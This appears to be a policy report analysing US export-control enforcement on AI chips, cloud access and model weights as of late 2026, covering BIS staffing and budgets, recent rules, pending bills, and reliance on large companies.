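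Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026) quotes the agency's request for "$450 million and 1,077 positions". The 1,077 is the total number of posts, although Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase For FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement* (2026) describes them all as new. BIS used the same wording a year earlier, when it asked for $303 million and 830 positions, and the staffing table in that request shows that 830 was the whole agency, 245 more than in 2024.

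The itemised additions for 2027 also suggest that 1,077 is the total number of posts. In his testimony *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that the enforcement unit would grow from 299 posts to 669. That increase of 370 matches the 290 agents, 57 analysts and 23 support specialists in the request. Another 38 engineers and technical experts and 40 people for tariff work bring the increase to 448. If 1,077 is the total, BIS now has about 629 posts, a plausible increase from 585 in 2024.

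Congress has not yet decided on the increase. On 13 May, the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 for a bill that would give BIS the full $450 million (*FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*; *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). A Senate Appropriations Committee draft dated 12 November would provide about $414 million (*Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related*, 2026). A large increase therefore looks likely, though the House committee also backed the full request for 2026 and the final figure was $68 million lower.

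The increase will probably come late. The fiscal year began on 1 October, but *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on 30 November that Congress had not completed the annual spending bills and that stopgap funding was due to run out on 11 December. Senators expected another stopgap until February or March, which would normally hold BIS at its existing funding level for five or six months of the year. BIS must then recruit and train new agents, so roughly the present staff will have to enforce both the older chip controls and the new cloud rule until well into 2027.

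### Signs of strain in 2025 and 2026

On 29 July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the agency's work appeared to have "ground to a halt". Warren is a political opponent of the administration, so the sources of the letter's figures matter.

| Figure in Warren's letter | Source that Warren cites | Caution |
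|---|---|---|
| Staff down by roughly 20% | A GAO report of June 2026 | This is the whole Commerce Department, not BIS |
| Licences took 62 days on average in 2025, against 38 in 2023 | Politico, and BIS annual reports for 2022 and 2023 | The 62 days seem to come from Politico and the 38 from BIS, which may have counted differently |
| 30,500 licence applications processed in 2025, 20% below the 2019–2023 average | BIS annual reports for 2023 and 2025 | Companies may have sent in fewer applications |
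| No additions to the Entity List after 9 October 2025 | BIS notices and Politico | Warren also asks why there were "only four additions" in 2026, apparently confusing them with four regulatory notices |
| More than 100 companies flagged as security risks but not listed | Reuters | Reuters relied on unnamed sources |

Warren was still asking BIS in July how many of its employees had left, so her letter does not show that the agency lost a fifth of its staff. The number of funded enforcement posts rose from 247 in 2024 to 299 in 2026, though funded posts can be vacant.

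A pause in additions to the Entity List weakens the controls more than slow licensing does. When a licence is delayed, the exporter loses business, but the chips stay where they are and no barred company gains anything. The list, however, needs constant additions because a barred company can set up a new subsidiary under a new name. BIS added 463 entries in 2022 and 465 in 2023, according to the letter. After nine months without additions, a seller or cloud company that relies on the list is checking customers against a list that is nine months out of date.

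Kessler described the same period very differently. Total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and by July 2026 BIS had imposed twice the administrative penalties it had in all of 2025. BIS reached a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment and fined Cadence Design Systems $95 million over chip-design software. Its agents also helped obtain an indictment of three people accused of a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia.

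These are real results, but annual penalty totals depend heavily on one or two large cases. BIS fined Seagate, a disk drive maker, $300 million in April 2023, nearly as much as all the penalties of 2025, so 2024 was an unusually low baseline. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) counts over $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, and the Applied Materials settlement alone could account for almost all of it. Of the cases Kessler named, only the indictment concerns the kind of hardware that the AI chip controls cover. The totals show that BIS can punish large companies with assets in the United States, but they are little evidence of how many servers reach China through small resellers.

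Lutnick has told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves, bringing in three to ten times their cost in fines each year. This is a persuasive argument for a larger budget, but expected fines are an awkward basis for choosing cases. An agent who needs to bring in fines will prefer to pursue an American manufacturer that can pay rather than a Malaysian shell company that will have disappeared before the judgment, even if the shell company has done more damage to the controls.

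### How overload spreads from one layer to another

Suppose BIS has 200 agents with 30 open cases each, 6,000 in all, and investigators discover a smuggling network that produces 1,500 new chip cases. (These are round numbers for illustration. BIS reported about 150 criminal investigators in its 2026 request.) If the agents take on every new case, each has 37.5, and the time per case falls by a fifth. If they take the new cases but stay at 30 each, they have to set aside 1,500 of the old cases, a quarter of the 6,000.

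Cases in the cloud and personnel layers also lose agents' time, even though nothing in those layers has changed, and they may well lose more than their share. A diverted server leaves an invoice and sometimes a crate in a warehouse. Technology can also leak through a conversation, a screen or a network connection, and according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, such transfers take extra scrutiny to detect, including computer forensics. If 300 of the 6,000 old cases concern rented computing power or deemed exports, and agents set aside the hardest work first, they could set aside all 300.

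The backlog can also last much longer than the surge that caused it. If the agency's 200 agents each close 10 cases a year and 1,900 new cases arrive in an ordinary year, the backlog shrinks by only 100 cases a year, and the extra 1,500 cases take 15 years to clear. With 50 more agents, the backlog shrinks by 600 a year and clears in two and a half years. A quarter more staff makes recovery six times as fast because the existing staff need almost all of their capacity to keep up with new cases. Under US export law, prosecutors and regulators currently have five years from a violation to act, so some cases in a long queue expire.

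Enforcement cases share BIS's engineers and lawyers as well as its agents. The engineers make licence determinations, which are formal findings on whether an item needed a licence. Agents and prosecutors use their technical advice to obtain warrants and bring charges, and the engineers testify at trials. In its 2026 request, BIS counted 33 technical staff for about 150 investigators. If each investigator had the average 23 cases, there were over 100 cases for each engineer. Cases can also wait on BIS's lawyers, because the agency's chief counsel handles civil fines and orders that ban a company from exporting.

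Hiring only agents would therefore shift the delay from investigators to engineers. The 2027 request includes 38 more technical staff along with the 290 agents. Added to the numbers in the earlier request, these hires would bring the ratio to about six investigators per engineer, up from fewer than five. The engineers would be busier than they are now, unless BIS hired more of them with its 2026 money or sent some of the new agents to posts abroad that produce few prosecutions.

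Demands from outside AI can also overload BIS. The engineers work in the unit that reviews export licences, which also runs tariff investigations. BIS launched 12 of these between January 2025 and June 2026. The controls on Russia also drew on BIS resources after 2022. A staff shortage that starts this way is a common cause of failure. When the surge comes from chip smuggling itself, the overload is a cascade, because the smuggling cases occupy the staff who would have noticed a failure in the cloud layer.

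Outsiders may not be able to tell from the statistics that an agency is overloaded. An agency with too many cases opens fewer new ones, so detected violations can fall while actual violations rise.

### Too few people or too little will

A shortage of staff and a reluctance to act can produce the same problems, such as old cases and an outdated list. One way to tell the two causes apart is to ask whether more money would change the result.

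More money would probably help with investigations. Kessler told the House committee that enforcement resources were "spread too thin", and the caseload figures support this, even allowing for some exaggeration. The administration is unlikely to want weak enforcement, since it asked Congress to more than double the enforcement staff.

More money would help the Entity List much less. Adding a company requires a file of evidence and a decision. If the sources quoted by Reuters are right, officials had already flagged more than 100 companies as security risks, so most of the work was done and only the decision remained. A shortage of resources alone also seems unlikely to explain why additions fell from over 460 a year to none for nine months while the agency's budget was rising. Senior officials probably chose not to add companies, although unnamed sources are weak evidence for any particular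 motive.

Licence delays may reflect both a shortage of staff and a lack of will. Warren cites reports that Kessler was holding up applications to review large numbers of related documents. If that is true, the applications are waiting on one official, and hiring more agents at BIS will not clear them. Sheppard Mullin points out that the 2027 request is almost entirely about enforcement and that BIS has said nothing in public about clearing the licence backlog. The staff shortage is partly a matter of will, because the department agreed with GAO's recommendation to draw up a long-term workforce plan, then told GAO in December 2025 that it did not intend to respond further.

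The stalled investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, raises the same question of whether the agency lacked resources or was reluctant to act. The answer affects the remedy, because a second agency can relieve a shortage by taking over cases but can make up for reluctance only if it does not answer to the same people.

### One agency or several routes

There are good reasons to keep export enforcement in one agency. Exporters need one interpretation of the rules, and if two agencies disagreed about whether a chip required a licence, a defendant could argue that nobody could have known what the law was. A single agency can also combine evidence. An analyst who has seen a Singapore company buy servers under a false address can recognise the company's name when it appears as a tenant in a Malaysian data centre. If two agencies each had half of this evidence, both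 might dismiss it.

Concentrating the work in one agency gives everyone who needs it the same intelligence picture only if that agency shares what it knows, and GAO found that BIS often does not. The departments of Defense, Energy and State review licence applications without ready access to all the relevant information, which is spread across several classified and unclassified systems. Officials at those departments also told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed licence conditions the agencies had agreed on, without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

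The FBI and Homeland Security already investigate illegal exports. Their agents handle 6 to 10 cases each, so they seem to have more capacity for new cases than BIS, though their cases may be more complex. Both work closely with BIS, which has agents in 14 FBI field offices. This helps the agencies share evidence, but some of the FBI's capacity for export cases therefore comes from BIS.

The technical findings are a bigger obstacle. To convict somebody of an illegal export, a prosecutor has to show that the item needed a licence, and BIS normally determines this. Even if FBI agents have time for a case, they may have to wait for the same few dozen engineers. But prosecutors can charge someone who steals model weights or training methods under trade-secret and computer-crime laws, which do not depend on whether BIS requires a licence. The FBI can therefore act fully independently of BIS on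 model weights and much of the personnel layer, but only partly independently on chips and rented computing power.

The FBI and BIS also receive their budgets through the same annual spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives $11.5 billion to the FBI and $414.2 million to BIS. A dispute in Congress over that bill delays funding for both agencies. Criminal investigators usually keep working through a government shutdown, so open cases would be affected less than hiring and licensing.

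**Allied prosecutors.** A prosecutor in Singapore or Malaysia works under local law and answers to a different government, so this is the only route that could make up for reluctance in Washington. If a buyer lied to a supplier about who would use the servers, the prosecutor may be able to charge fraud without proving that US law required a licence. But allied authorities often need US help to learn where the goods came from and where they were supposed to go. BIS works with enforcement bodies in Europe and Japan and with transshipment hubs such as Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, partly through its officers abroad. It had 12 of these officers in 2025 and 25 by July 2026, and wants 65. If they are overloaded, foreign prosecutors hear about fewer cases.

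Rewards for whistleblowers improve detection but don't add investigators. An employee of a server distributor may know more about a false invoice than any investigator could find out. BIS's budget language already lets it pay for information under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and both the president's request and the Senate draft keep that permission for 2027. But the money would come out of BIS's own budget, and the tip would go to an agent who already has 19 leads waiting. Rewards would create an enforcement route independent of BIS only if informers could take a case elsewhere, such as to the FBI or directly to a court, and even then an export case would probably need a licence determination from BIS.

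A second source of technical findings might reduce dependence on BIS more than a second group of agents would. The Defense and Energy departments already have specialists who assess sensitive technology for licence reviews. If the law let them issue licence determinations under BIS's rules, the FBI could bring an export case while BIS was overloaded, and exporters would still have only one set of rules to follow. But two sets of engineers could sometimes reach different conclusions about the same chip, so someone would need the authority to settle disagreements.

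As of December 2026, the chip and cloud layers both get a "partial" mark for dependence on BIS. If BIS stopped working, sellers and data centres would keep checking customers for fear of later prosecution, but the checks would weaken as that fear faded. The weight layer gets "none". The personnel layer gets a weak "partial", because BIS licenses deemed exports but the rule exempts most technology for AI chips. Official documents support the marks for chips, weights and personnel. The mark for the cloud layer is an inference from the text of a rule that BIS has enforced for less than three weeks.

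BIS therefore mainly links the chip and cloud controls, which both restrict access to computing power. Suppose that in a year of severe overload these two layers each fail with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1. A barred company then gets computing power with probability 1 − 0.7<sup>2</sup> = 0.51, up from 0.19. If the weight and personnel layers are unaffected, it gets both computing power and a model with probability 0.51 × 0.19, or 9.7 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent in an ordinary year. If it can make do with an openly published model, it needs only the computing power, which it gets with probability 51 per cent in the overloaded year.

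## Dependence on one government's decisions

Even if BIS got every agent and engineer it has asked for, it could still lose a control within days, because its staff only enforce the rules that senior officials choose to keep. Congress authorised the executive branch to regulate exports of goods, software and technology in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Chip licences, the cloud rule, deemed exports and the former licence for model weights all depend on that Act.

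Most federal agencies have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and allow a delay before the final version takes effect. Section 1762 of the Act exempts BIS from these requirements. It also exempts BIS from the law under which companies usually challenge federal rules in court, though they can still raise constitutional objections. BIS often invites comments anyway, but usually after the rule is in force.

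Other parts of the government may make the decision for BIS. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule on remote access and directed BIS to issue it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also negotiates with China on trade, so the same department helps write export controls and bargains with the country they are aimed at.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It extended the chip controls to the whole world and created the control on closed model weights. According to Hogan Lovells, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country, though companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries or territories were largely exempt. Most other countries could each import computing power equal to no more than about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips between 2025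 and 2027.

The rule also set conditions for the chip, cloud and weight layers in a single document. Buyers who used the partner exemption had to promise not to rent their chips to companies based elsewhere to train models covered by the weight control, unless BIS agreed. BIS's guidance told cloud companies to ask certain foreign-owned customers whether they planned to take such a model abroad.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). One of BIS's reasons was that giving dozens of countries second-tier status would have harmed relations with them, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks. This was mainly an objection to how the rule rationed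 chips, but the announcement also halted the weight licence and the conditions on renting because they were part of the same rule.

BIS's decision to stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule also cast doubt on the older licence requirement for selling advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. This requirement was in the same paragraph of the regulations as the new worldwide licence, so exporters wondered whether BIS had stopped enforcing both. For more than a year, a distributor who wanted to sell to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore could at least argue that no licence was needed. BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the older requirement still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) explains.

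The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. The rescinding text withdraws the worldwide licence requirement and the Diffusion Rule's other changes. It also removes 4E091, the category for model weights, but its summary does not mention them, although it covers data centres, five countries with a high risk of diversion, chip factories and the rescission. According to Morrison Foerster, at least two parts of the Diffusion Rule survived, an exemption for companies that make or store chips and BIS's authority over foreign-made chips that depend on US technology, wherever they are sent.

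Officials removed the model-weight licence in a document mostly about something else. This changed little in practice, but the licence might have been useful later.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The document that deleted the control on model weights also strengthened the controls on chips and cloud computing. It requires a licence for data centres, wherever they are located, that supply a "significant volume" of computing power to China-headquartered companies. This requirement ended much of the freedom to rent computing power that BIS had allowed since 2009.

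The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS added to its chip controls with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Reaching it takes about 760 H100s or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

The threshold also applies to linked data centres, which share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting one cluster among three buildings. But a customer that rents 500 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators may stay below the threshold at every one and still have 5,000 chips. Training a large model on them would be awkward, but the customer could use them to run one for many users.

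The rule also requires a licence for China to rent large quantities of chips, but BIS will consider each application case by case, so officials can approve as much access as they like without changing the rule. This makes it weaker than some descriptions suggest, including McGuire (2026), who calls it a prohibition in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shoppers and social media users see, need no licence. The same chips can train language models, so somebody has to check what customers claiming this exemption do with them.

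On chips, the rule adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

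A single decision strengthened both the chip and cloud controls, but it also tied them more closely together. The cloud rule uses the chip rule's product categories and its list of embargoed countries. If officials raised the performance threshold for category 3A090, the main category for AI chips, every chip below the new threshold would drop out of both controls on the same day.

BIS filed the rule days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid reports about a business associate whose company may have sent chips to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The scandal may have affected the rule's timing, but it probably didn't change much of the content. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* calls the rule long-awaited, and officials are unlikely to have written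 its 132 pages in a few days.

### The Affiliates Rule and the trade truce

On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. Six weeks later it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce that the United States and China had reached in Busan, South Korea.

When the year ended, BIS extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The notice cites BIS's legal authority but gives no policy reason for the extension and does not mention China. It also states that BIS did not consider the public comments it had received on the rule.

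The dates suggest that BIS granted its extension because the truce had been extended. On 23 September Bessent had announced that the truce would run until 10 January instead of expiring in November, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) also connects the two extensions. China extended the suspension of some of its own measures by two months on the day the BIS notice appeared. These included tariffs, port fees and export controls on 16 American organisations, according to Ma's article in the state-run Global Times, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026). Ma also mentions a video call between the two governments on 6 November, but it cannot have prompted the BIS notice, which was filed the day before.

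By 10 January the Affiliates Rule will have been in force for about six weeks and suspended for fourteen months. The suspension matters less for the most advanced chips than for other goods, because a company whose ultimate parent is in China needs a licence for those chips anyway. It leaves a wider gap for companies with several owners. If one Chinese company on the Entity List owns 30 per cent of a Singapore firm and another owns 25 per cent, the Affiliates Rule would cover the firm, but the firm may have no single parent in China that would trigger the chip licence requirement. The Entity List also restricts software and technology, including unpublished model weights, so the suspension makes these easier for such a firm to obtain.

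A barred company that expects the two governments to keep bargaining has a reason to wait and see which controls they trade away. Bessent said in September that the two governments had discussed "a bigger deal". It is not publicly known whether such a deal would include the chip and cloud controls.

The event on the dependency map is a US government decision to lift the export restrictions on China. The chip and cloud layers are marked "full" because sellers and data centres could then legally supply the companies that the controls are meant to exclude. The weight layer is marked "none" because there is no licence left to withdraw and laboratories would still guard their models. The personnel layer is marked "partial" because deemed-export licences could be dropped, but employers' vetting and the laws against theft would remain. These marks are inferences from the law as of December 2026.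 Actual decisions have been milder, such as the January 2026 change to case-by-case review for some chips.

### Whether Congress can fix the controls

One remedy is for Congress to write the controls into a statute, which officials cannot suspend by publishing a notice. Four relevant bills would limit the executive to very different degrees.

| Bill | What it would do | Status on 5 December 2026 |
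|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Keep restrictions on sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months | Included in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, including a ban on exporting immersion lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML to China | Pending |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to verify where exported AI chips are | No sign that it has become law |
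| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS explicit authority over remote access | Passed by the House in January 2026, no sign that it has become law |

McGuire, who favours tighter controls, expects Congress to pass three export-control measures by the end of the year, including the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts. Senator Jim Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026), but Congress has not finished the bill. The House passed its own version that month by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee.

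Both chambers have to agree on a single text, and negotiators can drop a provision that only one chamber wants, as they did in December 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that the defence bill should leave out the new chip provisions because they would harm the AI chip industry. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January must start again in the next one.

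Even if all four bills passed, the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS more authority without requiring BIS to use it. The added authority would still be useful, because the 2018 Act deals with exports and transfers of items, which may be why BIS attached the November rule to the hardware rather than to the rental contract. Explicit authority over remote access would make the control harder to challenge, but a future administration could still withdraw the control.

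While in force, the AI Overwatch Act would prevent the executive branch from lifting the restrictions on Blackwell chips in return for a trade concession. However, it guarantees the restrictions for only 18 months and names a specific product. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year or two, so the Act's wording has to cover Blackwell's successors for it to remain useful.

The Chip Security Act would help BIS detect diversion, such as a server licensed for Malaysia running in Shenzhen, but the government would still have to act on that information. The MATCH Act targets China's ability to make its own chips, which none of the four layers controls. None of the bills would restore the licence for model weights.

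A statute may not reduce this dependence if the same executive enforces it. The law on TikTok is a recent test. In 2024 Congress required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to American app stores, and the Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. Three days later President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he then extended the order several times. Apple and Google still kept the app out of their stores for almost a month because they risked enormous fines under the law. They restored it only after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be punished.

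The law affected Apple and Google, but its effect was fragile. A chip ban might hold up better, because Nvidia would have to openly violate it by shipping billions of dollars' worth of chips, and a later administration could prosecute within the five-year statute of limitations. Nvidia would also have to consider its shareholders and lenders. By contrast, when BIS formally suspends a regulation, sales during the suspension are legal, so no later official can punish them.

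Smuggling is already illegal, so a new prohibition makes little difference to smugglers if the government loses interest in investigating resellers in Southeast Asia. A statute therefore protects best against an open decision to relax the controls and does little if officials quietly neglect to enforce them. Congress can demand reports and hold hearings, but courts rarely order an agency to bring a case.

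A statute also has to cover both routes to computing power. Suppose that the chip and cloud layers each fail independently with probability 0.1 in an ordinary year, and that there is also a 5 per cent chance that the government lifts both restrictions. (Again, these are illustrations.) The probability that a barred company gets computing power is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.19 ≈ 0.23.

If Congress makes only the chip restriction permanent, the probability is still 0.23, because the government can lift the cloud restriction and the company can then rent the chips it isn't allowed to buy. If Congress makes both restrictions permanent, the probability falls to 0.19. The AI Overwatch Act would make part of the chip restriction permanent, but none of the four bills would make the cloud restriction permanent.

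### The case for flexibility

The executive's freedom to change the rules quickly also has advantages. The November rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. If BIS had published a proposal and waited for comments, Chinese companies and their suppliers would have had months to buy chips through Malaysia and Singapore. BIS also closed the rental gap before Congress did, even though the House had already passed a bill on the subject.

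Officials can also correct mistakes more easily when a control is not written into law. If Congress had enacted the AI Diffusion Rule, an administration that thought it was damaging relations with dozens of friendly countries would have needed a majority in both chambers to change it. Product names and performance thresholds go out of date even faster than alliances do. A control that the government can suspend also gives it some leverage in negotiations. China has suspended some of its measures during the truce, though nobody outside the talks can say how much of that was in exchange for the suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

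But officials do not always use their power to act quickly. BIS introduced the chip controls in October 2022 and took four more years to restrict remote access. Officials can use the same procedure to relax a control just as quickly. BIS filed the extension of the Affiliates Rule suspension on 5 November 2026, and it took effect on 9 November.

Congress could preserve most of the advantages by setting a minimum level for the chip and cloud controls. BIS could still tighten them at once, but would need Congress's approval to relax them below that level. This would leave American negotiators less room to bargain. If the minimum had included the Affiliates Rule in 2025, they could not have offered to suspend it in Busan without going back to Congress, and China might have kept more of its own restrictions in place.

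## Dependence on the same companies

Even if Congress wrote every control into law, companies would still do most of the checking, and a few large ones do it for several types of control. These large companies also own shares in the laboratories they sell chips to and host models for.

| Company | AI business | Stakes and contracts, as announced | Layers in which it applies a control |
|---|---|---|---|
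| Nvidia | Designs most of the chips used for frontier AI, rents out some computing power, publishes models openly | $30 billion for shares in OpenAI (February 2026), up to $10 billion for shares in Anthropic (November 2025), earlier investments in xAI | Chip (major), cloud (minor), personnel |
| Google | Designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, runs a cloud, develops Gemini | About 14% of Anthropic (March 2025), a contract to supply Anthropic with up to a million TPUs (October 2025), a stake in SpaceX since 2015 | Chip (minor), cloud (major), weight (major), personnel |
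| Amazon | Designs Trainium chips, runs the largest cloud, develops models and hosts Anthropic's | $8 billion invested in Anthropic by November 2024, a $38 billion cloud contract with OpenAI (November 2025), up to $50 billion for shares in OpenAI (February 2026) | Chip (minor), cloud (major), weight (major), personnel |
| Microsoft | Designs Maia chips, runs a cloud, develops models and hosts OpenAI's | About 27% of OpenAI and a $250 billion cloud contract with it (October 2025), up to $5 billion for shares in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power (November 2025) | Chip (minor), cloud (major), weight (major), personnel |
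| SpaceX | Took over xAI, which develops Grok, in February 2026, and runs the Colossus data centres in Tennessee | Buys its chips mainly from Nvidia, counts Google among its shareholders | Cloud (minor), weight (major), personnel |

Later funding rounds may have changed the percentages. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are rated "minor" for chips because they mostly rent out the chips they design, but they must still follow the export rules when they ship servers to their own data centres abroad.

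OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, but Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft have all invested or agreed to invest in both. A cloud company that owns part of a laboratory loses money if somebody steals the laboratory's best model, so it has a good reason to guard the weights. After a theft, it also has a reason to keep quiet, because the news would lower the value of its stake.

### How one company can weaken several checks

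**Commercial interest.** Suppose a customer in Singapore buys $200 million of servers a year from a company and rents another $200 million of computing power from it. A compliance officer who questions the customer's ownership puts $400 million of sales at risk. If managers need those sales to meet a target, they may press for leniency in the checks on both server sales and rentals in the same quarter.

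Senators raised this concern on 3 December 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified about chip smuggling and the company's dealings with Megaspeed. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren accused Huang of boosting profits at the expense of national security. Huang testified that Nvidia had complied with export controls. The senators' accusations don't show that Nvidia relaxed any particular check to make a sale.

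A company may keep one customer database for all its products, so one mistake can affect several of them. If a clerk records a Chinese-owned firm as Singaporean, both the chip sales team and the cloud team will accept it. Suppose each team would wrongly accept 5 per cent of disguised customers. If the teams keep separate records and make independent mistakes, 0.25 per cent of these customers would get past both teams, compared with 5 per cent if they share a database.

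That twentyfold increase applies to a customer that must fool both teams. A customer that only wants computing power needs to fool just one, and the shared database lowers its chance of success from 9.75 to 5 per cent. A shared database therefore does the most harm where a customer must pass one check after another.

**Government reliance on company facts.** A government review is one of those later checks, and it adds little if officials rely on the same information as the company. Suppose an exporter catches 80 per cent of buyers who lie about themselves. If BIS has its own information and catches 80 per cent of the rest, 4 per cent of the liars get through. If BIS only rereads what the exporter sent and catches 10 per cent of the rest, 18 per cent get through.

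### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

The rule of 15 January 2026 that moved some chips to case-by-case review depends heavily on what the exporter tells the government. It covers chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence for exports to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore.

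To get the easier review, the exporter must certify a long list of facts. It must report how many of the chips it has shipped to customers in the United States and show that sales to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need. Exports of each product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of US shipments of that product, measured by total processing performance since sales began.

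The cap still allows large exports. An exporter that has shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers may send 200,000 to China. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips could together perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold of the old weight control, in about two weeks. The cap also grows with every American sale. If an American buyer secretly sends a chip on to China, it remains a US shipment in the exporter's records, so it raises the legal limit by half a chip.

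The customer-screening condition extends the same application to the cloud layer. The exporter must describe how the Chinese buyer screens customers and secures its building. It must also list intended remote users who are located or headquartered in China or six other countries, and confirm that no military user or organisation on the Entity List will get remote access. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass on model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this requirement could stop a Chinese laboratory that rents the chips from openly publishing its model. It does not protect the models that American laboratories keep secret, so the application mainly covers the chip and cloud layers.

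The rule is much stricter about who tests the chips. An American laboratory must itself choose and test a sample from every shipment. The laboratory may not own any part of the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, and may earn only its testing fee from the export. The Bureau of Industry and Security can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time, for any reason. A laboratory that wants repeat business still has some reason to please the exporter, but it has no share in a sale that may be worth billions.

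That independence applies only to the chips' technical performance, which is easy for outsiders to test anyway.

| Certified fact | Who supplies it | Who else can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | Exporter | The testing laboratory, or any engineer with one of the chips |
| Exports to China under the 50% cap | Exporter | US customs, from export filings |
| US shipments under the 50% cap | Exporter | BIS, by comparing invoices with American customers' records |
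| No delay to American orders | Exporter | American customers, who can complain |
| No diversion of factory capacity | Exporter | The chip factory, in part, though nobody can observe what it would otherwise have made |
| No military user | Exporter, largely from the buyer | US intelligence agencies, sometimes |
| Customer checks and physical security | Buyer, through the exporter | Inspectors, if China lets them in |
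| List of remote users | Buyer, through the exporter | Almost nobody outside the buyer's data centre |
| No transfer of weights | Buyer, through the exporter | Almost nobody, since a copied file need not show which chips trained it |

The last column is an inference from how these records and inspections work. Under the rule, BIS "will routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certification by whatever methods it finds appropriate. BIS expected only about 100 more applications a year, so its staff could examine each one closely. But when they check answers about remote users, they will often have only the buyer's list to compare them with.

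The facts about chips are therefore easier to verify than the facts about cloud access. An honest exporter can also certify something false, because it may have no way to check what the buyer says. A buyer that conceals that it is acting for a military laboratory is unlikely to list that laboratory as a remote user, so the same lie undermines both halves of the application.

### The case for integrated companies

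The controls may work better when a few large companies run several of them, because an integrated company sees more of each customer. If Amazon refuses a cloud customer who then returns under another name to use a hosted model, the two accounts may share a bank card, an address or an administrator. Separate companies would each hold only part of that evidence, and privacy law or rivalry might keep them from sharing it.

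An integrated company can also cut off a customer everywhere at once. And it has more to lose than a small reseller, which can close and reopen under a new name. If BIS banned Amazon or Nvidia from exporting, the company would lose much of its business.

With fewer companies, a barred customer also has fewer places to try. If three cloud companies each have a 10 per cent chance of running lax checks in a given year, independently of each other, the chance that at least one is lax is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 27 per cent. With one company it is 10 per cent.

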